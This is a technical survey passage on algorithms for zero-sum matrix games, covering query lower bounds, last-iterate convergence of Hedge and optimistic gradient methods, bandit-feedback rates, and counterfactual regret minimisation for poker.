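The algorithm finds a suitable penalty by bisection, comparing the move that each trial value produces with $\alpha_t^2$. This takes only a logarithmic number of trials. The search also keeps $D_t$ from being much larger than $\alpha_t^2$. Over such a short move, a squared distance with fixed weights approximates the relative entropy to within a constant factor, and the inner solver relies on this approximation.

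The inner solver finds the equilibrium of each penalised game. It keeps a model $M$ of the payoff table, initially all zeros. To measure how much of the table is still unknown, it multiplies each entry $A_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{x(i)\,y(j)}$, where $x$ and $y$ are strategies near the current pair. Since each strategy's probabilities sum to 1 and the payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, the squares of the rescaled entries sum to at most 1.

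The solver treats the model as known and runs mirror-prox on the rest, with a step size of 1/τ, much larger than the usual analysis allows. The step makes progress if the unknown part $B$ of the rescaled table has little effect on the directions in which the players move. Otherwise, the query reveals two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $\sigma = u^\top B v \ge \tau$, and the solver adds $\sigma u v^\top$ to the model. This lowers the sum of the squared entries of $B$ by $\sigma^2 \ge \tau^2$, so it can happen at most 1/τ² times. Every query therefore either brings the players closer to the solution or improves the model. Karmarkar and colleagues call this approach "smooth until proven guilty".

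With penalty $\alpha$, the solver needs about $\tau/\alpha$ queries that make progress and at most $1/\tau^2$ that improve the model. Setting $\tau = \alpha^{1/3}$ makes both numbers $\alpha^{-2/3}$, whereas ordinary mirror-prox needs $1/\alpha$ queries. With $\beta = \varepsilon^{1/3}$, the outer loop takes about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ steps of at most $\varepsilon^{-2/9}$ queries each, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ queries.

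This 2025 version starts every penalised game with an empty model. Karmarkar and colleagues reached $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ by instead reusing information from earlier queries. The rescaled table changes whenever the strategies change, so the new algorithm models the differences between the rescaled tables at past steps, which stay fixed. To reconstruct the table at step 13, for example, it starts from step 0 and adds the differences from 0 to 8, 8 to 12 and 12 to 13. This follows the binary expansion 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so the number of models it combines grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

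Modeling the differences takes few queries only if the strategies also stay close over these longer jumps, so the algorithm adds more penalties. In step 12, it penalizes the players for moving away from their strategies in steps 10 and 8, as well as step 11. Improving the models then takes about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ queries over the whole run, and each of the $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ steps needs only a logarithmic number of other queries.

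Making fewer queries doesn't necessarily save computing time, because the algorithm must store its models and use them in every step. If the table is in memory, a query is one multiplication from each side, which may take less time than the extra work needed to avoid it.

### Why about ε^(−2/3) queries are necessary

Lower bounds are hard to prove here because a single query can return a lot of information. Suppose every entry of the table is 0 or 1, and the column player chooses the columns with probabilities proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After rescaling, the binary digits of each row's expected payoff are that row's entries, so one query reveals the whole table. Hadiji and colleagues show that one query is enough if the entries come from any known countable set, such as the fractions. This method is impractical, since with 1,000 columns the answers would need about 300 decimal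 places, but it means that nobody can prove a lower bound above one query using tables of zeros and ones.

Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, use random real-valued vectors instead. For a deterministic method that makes T queries, they build the table

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j\,(b_{j-1}-b_j)^\top + a_{T+1}\, b_T^\top ,$$

where $b_0$ has the same positive number c in every entry. They choose the other vectors while the method runs, and make each one orthogonal to the queries so far. As in Tsuchiya's construction, later terms then don't change earlier answers. The $a_j$ also have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, so the intermediate terms cancel if the row player weights the rows by the sum of all the $a_j$:

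$$(a_1 + \dots + a_{T+1})^\top A = b_0^\top .$$

With these weights, the row player earns the same positive amount against every column. The method can't find them because $a_{T+1}$ is orthogonal to its final answer, so the last term of the table contributes nothing. Kornowski and Shamir prove that, without this term, the row player always earns zero or less against at least one column.

Some of the weights are negative, so they aren't probabilities. We can fix this by giving each row a twin with the opposite payoffs and replacing a negative weight on a row with a positive probability on its twin.

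Once the weights are rescaled into a strategy and all payoffs are kept between −1 and 1, the row player earns about $T^{-3/2}$ less than it could, up to logarithmic factors. This shortfall is at least ε when T is below about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, which matches the algorithm's bound. The construction needs on the order of T actions for one player and T² log T for the other.

When ε is fixed, this bound doesn't grow with the size of the table. Tsuchiya partly fills this gap by proving that every deterministic method with an accuracy of 1/6 or better needs at least (log₂ n)/48 queries on some n-by-n table.

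Like Tsuchiya's construction, Kornowski and Shamir's covers only deterministic methods. Wu and Fang proved the same exponent for randomised methods that succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every table, in *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (October 2026). They start with a square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, drawn before the method runs. Its smallest singular value measures how close the matrix comes to sending some direction to zero. After a limited number of queries, the unexplored part of the matrix is still random enough to change this value a lot, so no method can estimate it reliably from so few queries. Wu and Fang show how to use a fast game solver to solve linear systems, and how to use those solutions to estimate the singular value, so a fast enough solver would make a reliable estimate possible.

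Their lower bound is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-2/3}}{\log^{7/3}(1/\varepsilon)\,\log\log(1/\varepsilon)} ,$$

and it already applies to tables with about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ actions per player. Colombo, an automated research system that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out nearly all of the research.

### Strategies built from best responses

In fictitious play, each query returns only one best response. After T rounds, a player's average strategy uses at most T actions, so it can't be better than the best strategy limited to T actions.

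In 1994, Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, showed that a player can come close to the value with a number of actions proportional to the logarithm of the opponent's. Althöfer proved the same result independently. Suppose the row player draws k actions at random from an optimal mixture, with repeats allowed, and plays each draw with probability 1/k. Against any fixed column, each draw earns at least $v$ on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of the k draws is below $v - \delta$ is at most $e^{-k\delta^2/2}$. The probability that this happens for at least one of the n columns is therefore at most

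$$n\,e^{-k\delta^2/2}, \qquad \text{which is below 1 when} \qquad k > \frac{2\ln n}{\delta^2} .$$

So some set of draws secures at least $v - \delta$ against every column. Against an opponent with 2¹⁰⁰ actions, 2,219 draws are enough to come within 0.25 of the value, no matter how many actions the player has.

The proof shows that a small strategy exists but gives no way to find one without already knowing an optimal mixture. A player who best responds to a Hedge opponent finds one that uses no more actions than the bound above.

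Lipton and Young used small strategies to construct hard tests for circuits. In their game, one player picks a circuit of size s and the other picks an input of b bits. The second player wins if the circuit gives the wrong answer to a fixed yes-or-no question about the input. Suppose only circuits of size 27bs or more can answer correctly on every input. Then, for large enough b, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong.

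Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi showed in 2007 that in some games a strategy must mix a number of actions that grows with log n, even at a fixed accuracy. For example, a probability calculation on random tables of zeros and ones shows that there is a 1,000-by-1,000 table in which the column player can hold every row to at most 0.57 by mixing all columns equally. In the same table, for any five columns, some row has a 1 in all five, so a column player who uses only five columns concedes 1 however they mix them.

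The factor 1/ε² is also necessary. If the column player mixes k columns of a random table equally, each row's payoff is an average of k coin flips, which typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/√k. With n rows, the highest payoff exceeds 1/2 by about $\sqrt{\log n/k}$. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that the column player can't avoid this by choosing the columns or their weights more carefully. A strategy within ε of optimal needs on the order of log n/ε² columns, provided this number is below roughly √n. Ignoring constants, for an accuracy of about 0.1 the bound applies only to tables with more than about two million actions per player, so the running example is too small for it.

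On such tables, any method that adds at most one best response per round to a player's strategy needs at least on the order of log n/ε² rounds. Such methods include fictitious play, the best responder against Hedge, and double-oracle methods, which repeatedly solve the game restricted to the actions found so far. The gap of order n/T in the experiments with almost greedy fictitious play is consistent with this bound, since it becomes small only after more than n rounds.

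A method that can mix actions on only one side needs about 1/ε² queries, even if it sees every opposing action's payoff. In one of Kornowski and Shamir's models, the method chooses weights for one player's actions, learns the resulting payoff against every opposing action, and reads the full payoff vector of one opposing action. They build a table with T + 1 opposing actions. Each action's payoff vector is orthogonal to the others and to all the weights the method tried before reading it. After T rounds, at least one of these actions is unread, and the method's answer gets a payoff of zero against it. A combination of all T + 1 payoff vectors would get about 1/√T against every action, up to logarithms. Mirror-prox and the newer algorithms need fewer queries because they mix actions on both sides.

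### When both players have only best responses

The Hedge player sees the payoffs of all their actions in every round, but in a very large game both players may have to rely on best responses. Hazan and Koren (2015) study this case in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*. Each player has N actions and an oracle that returns a best response to any mixed strategy of the opponent in constant time. They show that approximating the value takes a total running time of √N, up to logarithmic factors, and give an algorithm that achieves this. Without the oracle, it takes about N.

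Hadiji and colleagues restate the lower bound in terms of queries. In each query, the method chooses a strategy for each player and receives one best response to each strategy. Some tables require on the order of √N/(log N)² queries to find a 1/4-equilibrium. With 2¹⁰⁰ actions per player, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ queries, ignoring constants. By the sampling argument, each player has a strategy within 0.25 of optimal that uses at most 2,219 actions, but finding one can take far more best responses than that. Fictitious play uses only best responses, so the lower bound also applies to its number of rounds, which rules out any upper bound that depends on N only through log N.

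The lower bound doesn't apply to matrix-vector queries, because the hard tables have entries from a known finite set and a single query of unlimited precision would reveal every entry. The bound also doesn't apply to ordinary statistical learning, where an oracle that finds the best of N candidates on past data lets a learner succeed in time of order log N.

Without an oracle, a method has to read the table entry by entry. The sampled version of Hedge reads on the order of N log N entries for a fixed accuracy. Finding an exact equilibrium can take far more. Fearnley and Savani showed that any randomised method has to read on the order of N² entries on average for some table. In their hard tables, the equilibrium uses every row and column. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) shows that fewer entries are enough when equilibrium strategies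 use few actions. If at most k rows and k columns appear in any equilibrium, its randomised algorithm finds every equilibrium with high probability after reading on the order of $Nk^5(\log N)^2$ entries.

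## Do the strategies being played converge, or only their averages?

The guarantees so far for Hedge and optimistic Hedge concern average strategies. The strategies that Hedge players actually use can move further from equilibrium while their averages approach it. Optimistic methods can make the strategies themselves converge, but for some of these methods, no single bound on the time this takes holds for every game.

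### Hedge on matching pennies

In matching pennies, the row player earns 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both to mix half and half. Suppose both use Hedge with η = 1, and the row player starts out favouring heads:

| Round | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | Gap of these strategies | Gap of the averages so far | Relative entropy from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
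| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.039 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 1.81 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.655 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 2.31 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 0.990 | 1.92 | 0.57 | 2.73 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 3.24 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 1.97 | 0.31 | 3.70 |

The players chase each other around the equilibrium and get further from it all the time. To see why, let $X$ and $Y$ be the log-odds with which the row and column players choose heads, and let $a$ and $b$ be their probabilities of heads minus their probabilities of tails. One round of Hedge changes $(X, Y)$ by $(2\eta b, -2\eta a)$. The relative entropy from the equilibrium to the current strategies is

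$$\ln\cosh(X/2) + \ln\cosh(Y/2),$$

whose gradient is $(a/2, b/2)$. The step is at right angles to this gradient, so it runs along the tangent to a curve of constant relative entropy. These curves bulge outwards, so a step along the tangent always ends outside the curve.

If the players moved continuously instead, they would stay on the curve and go round it forever. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove more generally that, for a family of learning rules, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

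The averages still converge to equilibrium. The average of $b$ over T rounds is the change in $X$ divided by 2ηT, so it is enough for the log-odds to grow more slowly than T. Once the probabilities are near 0 or 1, Hedge behaves much like fictitious play. The sum |X| + |Y| rises by about 2η each time a player changes sides, and these changes become less frequent over time. After T rounds, the sum is about 2.8η√T and the gap of the averages is about 1.4/√T, which reaches 0.01 after about 20,000 rounds. By then, each player is still switching between playing heads almost every time and playing tails almost every time.

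Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that Hedge drifts to the boundary, where some action has a probability close to zero, even if the equilibrium uses every action. Cheung and Piliouras showed in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) that Hedge fails to stay near equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proved that this drift also happens when players update on sampled actions.

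### When averaging is not an option

A player who stores a strategy as a list of probabilities can easily average past strategies. Averaging is much harder when a neural network represents the strategy, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally produce a network that plays the average of their strategies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, give this difficulty as one reason for the interest in last iterates. The player could instead draw a past strategy at random, but that requires storing every past network.

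Players can also do poorly in individual rounds even when their average strategies converge. The sum of the gaps over all rounds is the players' total dynamic regret, which compares each round's payoff with that of the best response in that round. In the matching pennies example, the gap is above 1 in every round after the first, so dynamic regret grows in proportion to T even though ordinary regret does not.

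### Turning the spiral inwards

Near the centre of matching pennies, the row player's expected payoff is $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure the row and column players' deviations from equilibrium. A plain gradient step of size $s$ adds $sb$ to $a$ and subtracts $sa$ from $b$. This multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 + s^2$, so the players spiral outwards as they do with Hedge.

Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses the same trial step and real step as mirror-prox, but with gradient updates:

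$$a' = a + s(b - sa) = (1-s^2)a + sb, \qquad b' = b - s(a + sb) = (1-s^2)b - sa .$$

The extra terms pull both players towards the centre, and each round now multiplies the squared distance by $1 - s^2 + s^4$, which is less than 1 for any step size $s$ below 1. With $s = 1/2$ and the row player again starting at 0.9, the gap is 0.80, 1.00, 0.85 and 0.69 over the first four rounds, and around 0.1 after 20 rounds.

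Optimistic gradient gets nearly the same correction without a trial step. The row player replaces $b_t$ with $2b_t - b_{t-1}$, predicting that the opponent will keep moving as in the last round. Since $b$ has just fallen by about $sa$, this prediction is close to the $b - sa$ that extragradient finds with an extra query. If a step would produce negative probabilities, the player moves to the nearest valid strategy instead.

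Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved that with a constant step size the gap of the last iterate falls like 1/√T for both methods. The constant in this bound depends on the game only through the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Golowich and colleagues had already proved a lower bound showing that the last iterate of these methods can't do better in general. The average of the iterates converges faster, at a rate of 1/T.

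The first part of the proof shows that each step reduces the players' squared distance from equilibrium at least in proportion to the step's squared length, so the squared step lengths have a bounded sum. At least one of the first T steps is therefore no longer than about 1/√T, and a short step means a small gap. This shows that the gap was small in some round, but not necessarily in the latest one. To extend the result to the latest round, Cai and colleagues needed a quantity that never rises. The gap itself can rise, as in the example above, so they used the part of the gradient that the players could still follow without leaving the set of valid strategies, with a small correction for optimistic gradient. Their original proof for extragradient came from a computer search and contained a polynomial identity in 27 variables.

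### A linear rate with a hidden constant

In any single game, optimistic gradient eventually does much better than 1/√T. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved a linear rate, which means that the distance to the nearest equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round:

$$\mathrm{dist}_t^2 \;\le\; 64\,\mathrm{dist}_1^2\,(1+\kappa)^{-t}, \qquad \kappa = \min\Big(\frac{16\,\eta^2 C^2}{81},\; \frac12\Big).$$

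The number C measures how strongly the payoffs push players who are away from equilibrium. At any distance d, some change of strategy must improve the players' payoffs at a rate of at least Cd. Every payoff table has a positive C, but it can be tiny. Take this game, where δ is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | 0 |
| Bottom | ½ | 1 |

At equilibrium, the column player chooses left with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the row player chooses top slightly less than half the time. If they instead play bottom and left, they are about 0.7 away from equilibrium, but the column player cannot gain by switching and the row player would gain only δ by switching to top. C is therefore at most about δ. For δ = 0.01 and the largest step size that the theorem allows, the theorem guarantees only that the squared distance halves about once every million rounds.

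That is pessimistic for this game, where simulations show optimistic gradient converging quickly. But Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng point out that in larger games 1/κ may be exponential in the number of actions. When it is, the 1/√T bound is tighter for a very long time.

Wei and colleagues also proved a linear rate for optimistic Hedge, assuming a unique equilibrium. The constants in this rate depend on $\exp(-\ln(mn)/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in either player's equilibrium strategy. With δ = 0.01, the column player chooses right with probability 1/101, and the expression equals $4^{-101}$, or about 10⁻⁶¹.

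### Why optimistic Hedge can take arbitrarily long

A better proof can't remove this dependence. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, used the same game to show that optimistic Hedge with a constant learning rate has no uniform last-iterate rate at all. Both players start at half and half, and play then goes through three stages:

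1. Bottom earns clearly more than top, so the row player moves towards bottom. Left then becomes cheaper than right, and the column player moves almost entirely to left.
2. Top is now slightly better, but by at most δ per round. The row player needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to get back to half and half. Meanwhile left keeps beating right, and its lead in the column player's totals grows to order 1/δ.
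3. The row player passes the equilibrium, and right becomes the cheaper column. But the column player still has to cancel the lead that left has built up, which takes another 1/δ rounds or so. During that time, the row player drifts well past the equilibrium.

The gap at the end of the third stage stays above a fixed constant, however small δ is. For any number of rounds T, choosing δ near 1/T gives a game in which the players are still far from equilibrium around round T. Optimistic Hedge does converge in each of these games, but no bound on the gap that depends only on T and the number of actions shrinks to zero as T grows.

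Optimistic gradient avoids the third stage because it keeps no running totals. Once the column player chooses left with probability 1, further evidence for left changes nothing, and the player starts moving back at the first evidence for right. Cai and colleagues call this forgetting. A method that applies the same squared-distance geometry to running totals fails like optimistic Hedge, and so do versions based on several other standard penalties. The proof of these failures covers constant learning rates, and Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing ones don't help.

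### Last, random and best iterates

Optimistic Hedge passes close to equilibrium during these stages, so a weaker guarantee might still hold. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) compare three measures: the gap in round T (last iterate), the average gap over rounds 1 to T (random iterate), and the smallest gap among those rounds (best iterate). The random iterate differs from the average iterate because it averages the strategies' gaps, not the strategies themselves.

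| | Optimistic gradient | Optimistic Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | $T^{-1/2}$ | No uniform rate |
| Random iterate | $T^{-1/2}$ | No faster than 1/log T |
| Best iterate | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ or better, for two-by-two games whose equilibrium uses every action |

The 1/log T limit comes from the third stage. The players reach this stage within about (1/δ) log(1/δ) rounds, then spend about 1/δ rounds with a large gap. These rounds therefore make up at least about 1/log T of the total.

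The best-iterate result combines two bounds on the gap, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. Early on, the players pass through a pair of strategies with a gap of order δ. Over longer runs, the average gap is at most of order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when $\delta = T^{-1/6}$, which gives the $T^{-1/6}$ rate. Someone who sees both players' payoffs can use this guarantee by computing the gap in each round and keeping the best pair. The players can't easily do this themselves, because each sees only one half of the gap.

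### Adding a penalty, or playing the average

Giving each player a small bonus, τ times the entropy of their mixture, can make the strategies themselves converge. The bonus favours mixtures closer to uniform, and simple methods then converge at a linear rate to the equilibrium of the modified game. In the original game, that equilibrium has a gap of order τ, up to logarithmic factors. With τ proportional to ε, reaching a gap of order ε, up to the same factors, takes about log(1/ε)/ε rounds.

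However, the players have to choose τ for a particular final round. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a guarantee for one chosen round is trivial to get, because the players can run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play their average strategies in round T. A useful guarantee should hold in every round. Lowering τ gradually achieves this, but the proven rate is only about $T^{-1/4}$. Restarting with a smaller τ and a longer horizon looks more promising. One published analysis claimed a rate of 1/T for this method, but Cai and colleagues found that its proof covers only some of the rounds.

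Their own solution is for both players to play the running average in every round. The learning algorithm runs in the background and produces hidden strategies $x_1, x_2, \dots$, while the player uses $\bar x_t$, the mean of the first t. The algorithm needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's hidden strategy $y_t$, but the player sees only the payoffs against $\bar y_t$. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover what is missing:

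$$A y_t \;=\; t\,A\bar y_t \;-\; \sum_{k<t} A y_k .$$

In the three rounds of Hedge on the lopsided game, the column player chose left with probabilities 0.500, 0.500 and 0.523. Under the new scheme, the column player uses the mean of these probabilities, 0.508, in round 3, and the row player sees top earn 0.381. Multiplying that by three gives 1.142, and subtracting 0.375 for each of the first two rounds leaves 0.392, which is what top earns against 0.523.

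The hidden strategies are therefore the same as if the players had used them openly, and any bound for the average iterate also bounds the last iterate. With optimistic Hedge, the gap of the strategies in play is at most (2 ln(mn) + 1)/T. In the running example, the gap is at most 0.01 from round 2,864 on. Earlier methods also had a uniform 1/T rate, but their bounds grew polynomially with the number of actions. The new scheme also shows that forgetting is not necessary in general, since a running average weights all past strategies equally.

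The scheme needs both players to cooperate. If the opponent plays anything other than a running average, the formula recovers the wrong payoffs. A player can guard against this by tracking their own regret and switching to a standard no-regret algorithm if their regret grows too large. The scheme also doesn't help with neural networks, because the player still has to compute an average.

A variant of Hedge in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging. It uses a trial step and a real step, as in mirror-prox, but with a very high learning rate for the trial step, so the trial strategies are close to best responses. In the matching pennies example, the row player anticipates that the column player will switch to tails. With a learning rate of 1/2 for the real step, the row player lowers the probability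 of heads from 0.9 to 0.77 in the first round.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the relative entropy from equilibrium falls in every round when the gap is above about 4η, where η is the learning rate of the real step. This brings the players to an approximate equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough, the gap then keeps shrinking each round by a constant factor that depends on the game. In experiments, the method matched optimistic gradient and sometimes beat it. But it isn't a no-regret algorithm, so it offers less protection against an opponent who plays differently.

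### When players see only sampled payoffs

With sampled payoffs, the average strategies can reach a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. Fiegel and colleagues proved that the last iterate's gap can't shrink faster than about $T^{-1/4}$ if neither player sees the other's actions. The last iterate is slower because good play by one player hides information from the other.

They use two-by-two games in which the second player should mix half and half, while the first player's best strategy depends on an unknown number ε. If the second player is a distance d from half and half, ε changes the first player's expected payoffs by only about dε. At d = 0, the first player learns nothing. Each round provides statistical information of order $(d\varepsilon)^2$, and finding the sign of ε takes a total of order 1:

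$$\varepsilon^2 \sum_{t=1}^T d_t^2 \approx 1 .$$

If the second player stays far from equilibrium, the sum is of order $T$ and the first player can detect an ε of order $T^{-1/2}$. But a last-iterate guarantee forces $d_t$ to shrink. If it shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, the sum is only of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the first player can't detect an ε below about $T^{-1/4}$. A first player who doesn't know the sign of ε has a gap of at least order ε in one of the two possible games.

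This bound applies to the root-mean-square gap, and so to any guarantee at least as strong. The limit for the expected gap is $T^{-1/3}$, because the players can make large but rare deviations. Fiegel and colleagues reach that rate by having both players explore in the same rounds and play their current best estimates in the others. The players need a shared random number to coordinate this.

For players without one, earlier methods guaranteed a gap of about $T^{-1/8}$ after T rounds with high probability. A sampled version of the running-average scheme improved this to $T^{-1/5}$. In phase t, each player repeats the same strategy for about $t^4$ rounds to estimate the payoffs, so the gap is about 1/t after about $t^5$ rounds.

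Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) reached the $T^{-1/4}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their method adds a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the player's probabilities, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The penalty's strength falls like $t^{-1/4}$ and the learning rate like $t^{-3/4}$. Payoff estimates for rare actions can be very large, as in Exp3, but the penalty also shrinks the player's steps for those actions enough to keep the effect of every estimate bounded. The guarantee holds with high probability for all rounds simultaneously, but its constants are large.

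Ignoring constants and the number of actions, the best known rates are:

| What each player sees | Strategies in play | Average strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Every action's expected payoff | $T^{-1}$ | $T^{-1}$ |
| A sampled payoff and the opponent's action | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| A sampled payoff only | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |

At the rates in the bottom row, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 million rounds for the strategies being played and 10,000 for their averages. In the middle row, the players can estimate the payoff table and play the equilibrium of their estimate, as long as they try every action often enough.

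Other results cover feedback between these cases. For players who see every action's payoff with random noise, the best rate that Cai, Luo and colleagues reported in 2025 was $T^{-1/7}$. That rate is unlikely to be the best possible, because the log-barrier method achieves a faster one with a single sampled payoff. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapt the running-average scheme to players who choose points from convex sets, such as prices or routes, and see only the exact payoff of the chosen pair. They prove a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability.

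## How fast is self-play in games with many moves, such as poker?

A table with one row for each complete plan is enormous even for a toy version of poker. In Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds, the players face 288 distinct decisions in total. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of such plans, or deterministic strategies, at more than 10⁸⁶. The obstacle is the work in each round of self-play, which would mean updating a weight for every plan. The number of rounds is manageable because regret bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of plans. Even with 10⁸⁶ plans per player, optimistic Hedge's bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 within about 79,000 rounds.

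Most of these plans share almost all their decisions, so strategies can be described more briefly. Romanovskii, and later Koller and colleagues, described a strategy by the probability that the player makes each sequence of their own moves. Expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities, and there are only about as many probabilities as moves in the game tree, so a linear program can find an exact equilibrium. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm used this method to solve Rhode Island hold'em, which has about 4 million decision points. Larger games need too much memory, because efficient linear programming methods use space that grows with the square of the number of decision points.

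### One small learner at each decision point

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which needs memory proportional only to the number of decision points. A decision point, or information set, is a group of positions that look the same to the player to move, such as positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. CFR runs a separate no-regret algorithm at each decision point to choose among the few actions available there.

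These algorithms use counterfactual values as payoffs. To find an action's counterfactual value, we suppose that the player chooses moves that lead to the decision point, takes the action and then follows their current strategy. We multiply the expected payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves needed to reach that point. If this probability is 0.1 and raising has an expected payoff of 2 chips, raising has a counterfactual value of 0.2, even if the player's current strategy never reaches that point.

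Let $v_t(I,a)$ be the counterfactual value of action a at decision point I in round t, and $x_t(I,a)$ the probability of choosing it. The local regret is

$$R(I) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T \Big(v_t(I,a) - \sum_b x_t(I,b)\,v_t(I,b)\Big),$$

and Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \sum_I \max\big(R(I),\,0\big).$$

This follows from comparing the player's strategy in one round with any fixed plan. The player can switch to the plan one decision at a time, following it for the first k decisions and the current strategy after that. Increasing k by one changes the expected payoff by the sum of the counterfactual gains from the plan's actions at the decision points it can reach for decision k + 1. Adding these changes over all k gives the plan's advantage in that round. Over all rounds, the gains at each decision point I total at most R(I), so the plan's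 total advantage is at most the sum of R(I) over the decision points it can reach.

If every local regret grows more slowly than T, so does the total regret, and the gap of the players' average strategies goes to zero. At each decision point, the average has to weight each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own moves lead there. Suppose this probability is 1 in round 1, when the player's strategy is to raise, and 0.1 in round 2, when it is to fold. The average strategy over the two rounds then raises with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%.

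### Regret matching

Most versions of CFR use regret matching at each decision point. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, or all actions equally if none is positive. Regret matching⁺ also resets negative totals to zero after every round.

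Suppose the totals for folding, calling and raising are 3, 1 and −4. Regret matching folds with probability 3/4 and calls with probability 1/4. If folding would lose 1 chip, calling would win 1 and raising would win 2, this mixture earns −0.5 on average. The regrets for the round are therefore −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If regret matching⁺ starts from the same position with raising's total already reset to zero, the update is:

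| | Totals before | Totals after | Next strategy (fold, call, raise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 3, 1, −4 | 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Regret matching⁺ | 3, 1, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Regret matching⁺ starts raising as soon as raising does well, while ordinary regret matching first has to work off the old losses.

The regret bound comes from the sum of the squared totals. Because the strategy is proportional to the totals, the new regrets are at right angles to them: 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1.5 + 0 × 2.5 = 0. The sum of squares therefore rises only by the squares of the new regrets, from 10 to 18.75 in the example, and resetting negative totals can only lower it. With k actions and payoffs in a range of width L, it rises by at most $kL^2$ per round, so no total exceeds $L\sqrt{kT}$ after T rounds. For a player with N decision points and at most k actions at each,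 CFR's bound on average regret is then

$$\frac{R}{T} \;\le\; \frac{L\,N\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

### From small abstractions to limit hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁸ positions. They grouped similar hands to reduce the game to 1.65 trillion positions and 57 million decision points. In each iteration, they sampled the cards and updated only the 6,378 decision points that those cards could reach. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than two weeks on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the reduced game was 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Exploitability is half the duality gap. It measures how much less than the game's value a player's strategy earns against a best response, averaged over the two players.

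A strategy that is nearly optimal in a reduced game can still be weak in the full game. Bowling and colleagues report that Hyperborean 2007, a competition program made with a variant of CFR, had an exploitability of 298 thousandths of a big blind per game in full limit hold'em, compared with 750 for folding every hand.

To solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, researchers used CFR⁺. Unlike the original CFR, it uses regret matching⁺, goes through the whole tree in every iteration, updates the players in turn and gives later strategies more weight in the average. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, proved that it has the same $T^{-1/2}$ rate as CFR. After merging equivalent hands, the game has 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, and storing the results without compression would have taken 262 terabytes. A cluster with 4,800 processor cores ran 1,579 iterations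 of about an hour each. This took 68.5 days and 900 core-years, including time spent computing an average strategy that the researchers later discarded.

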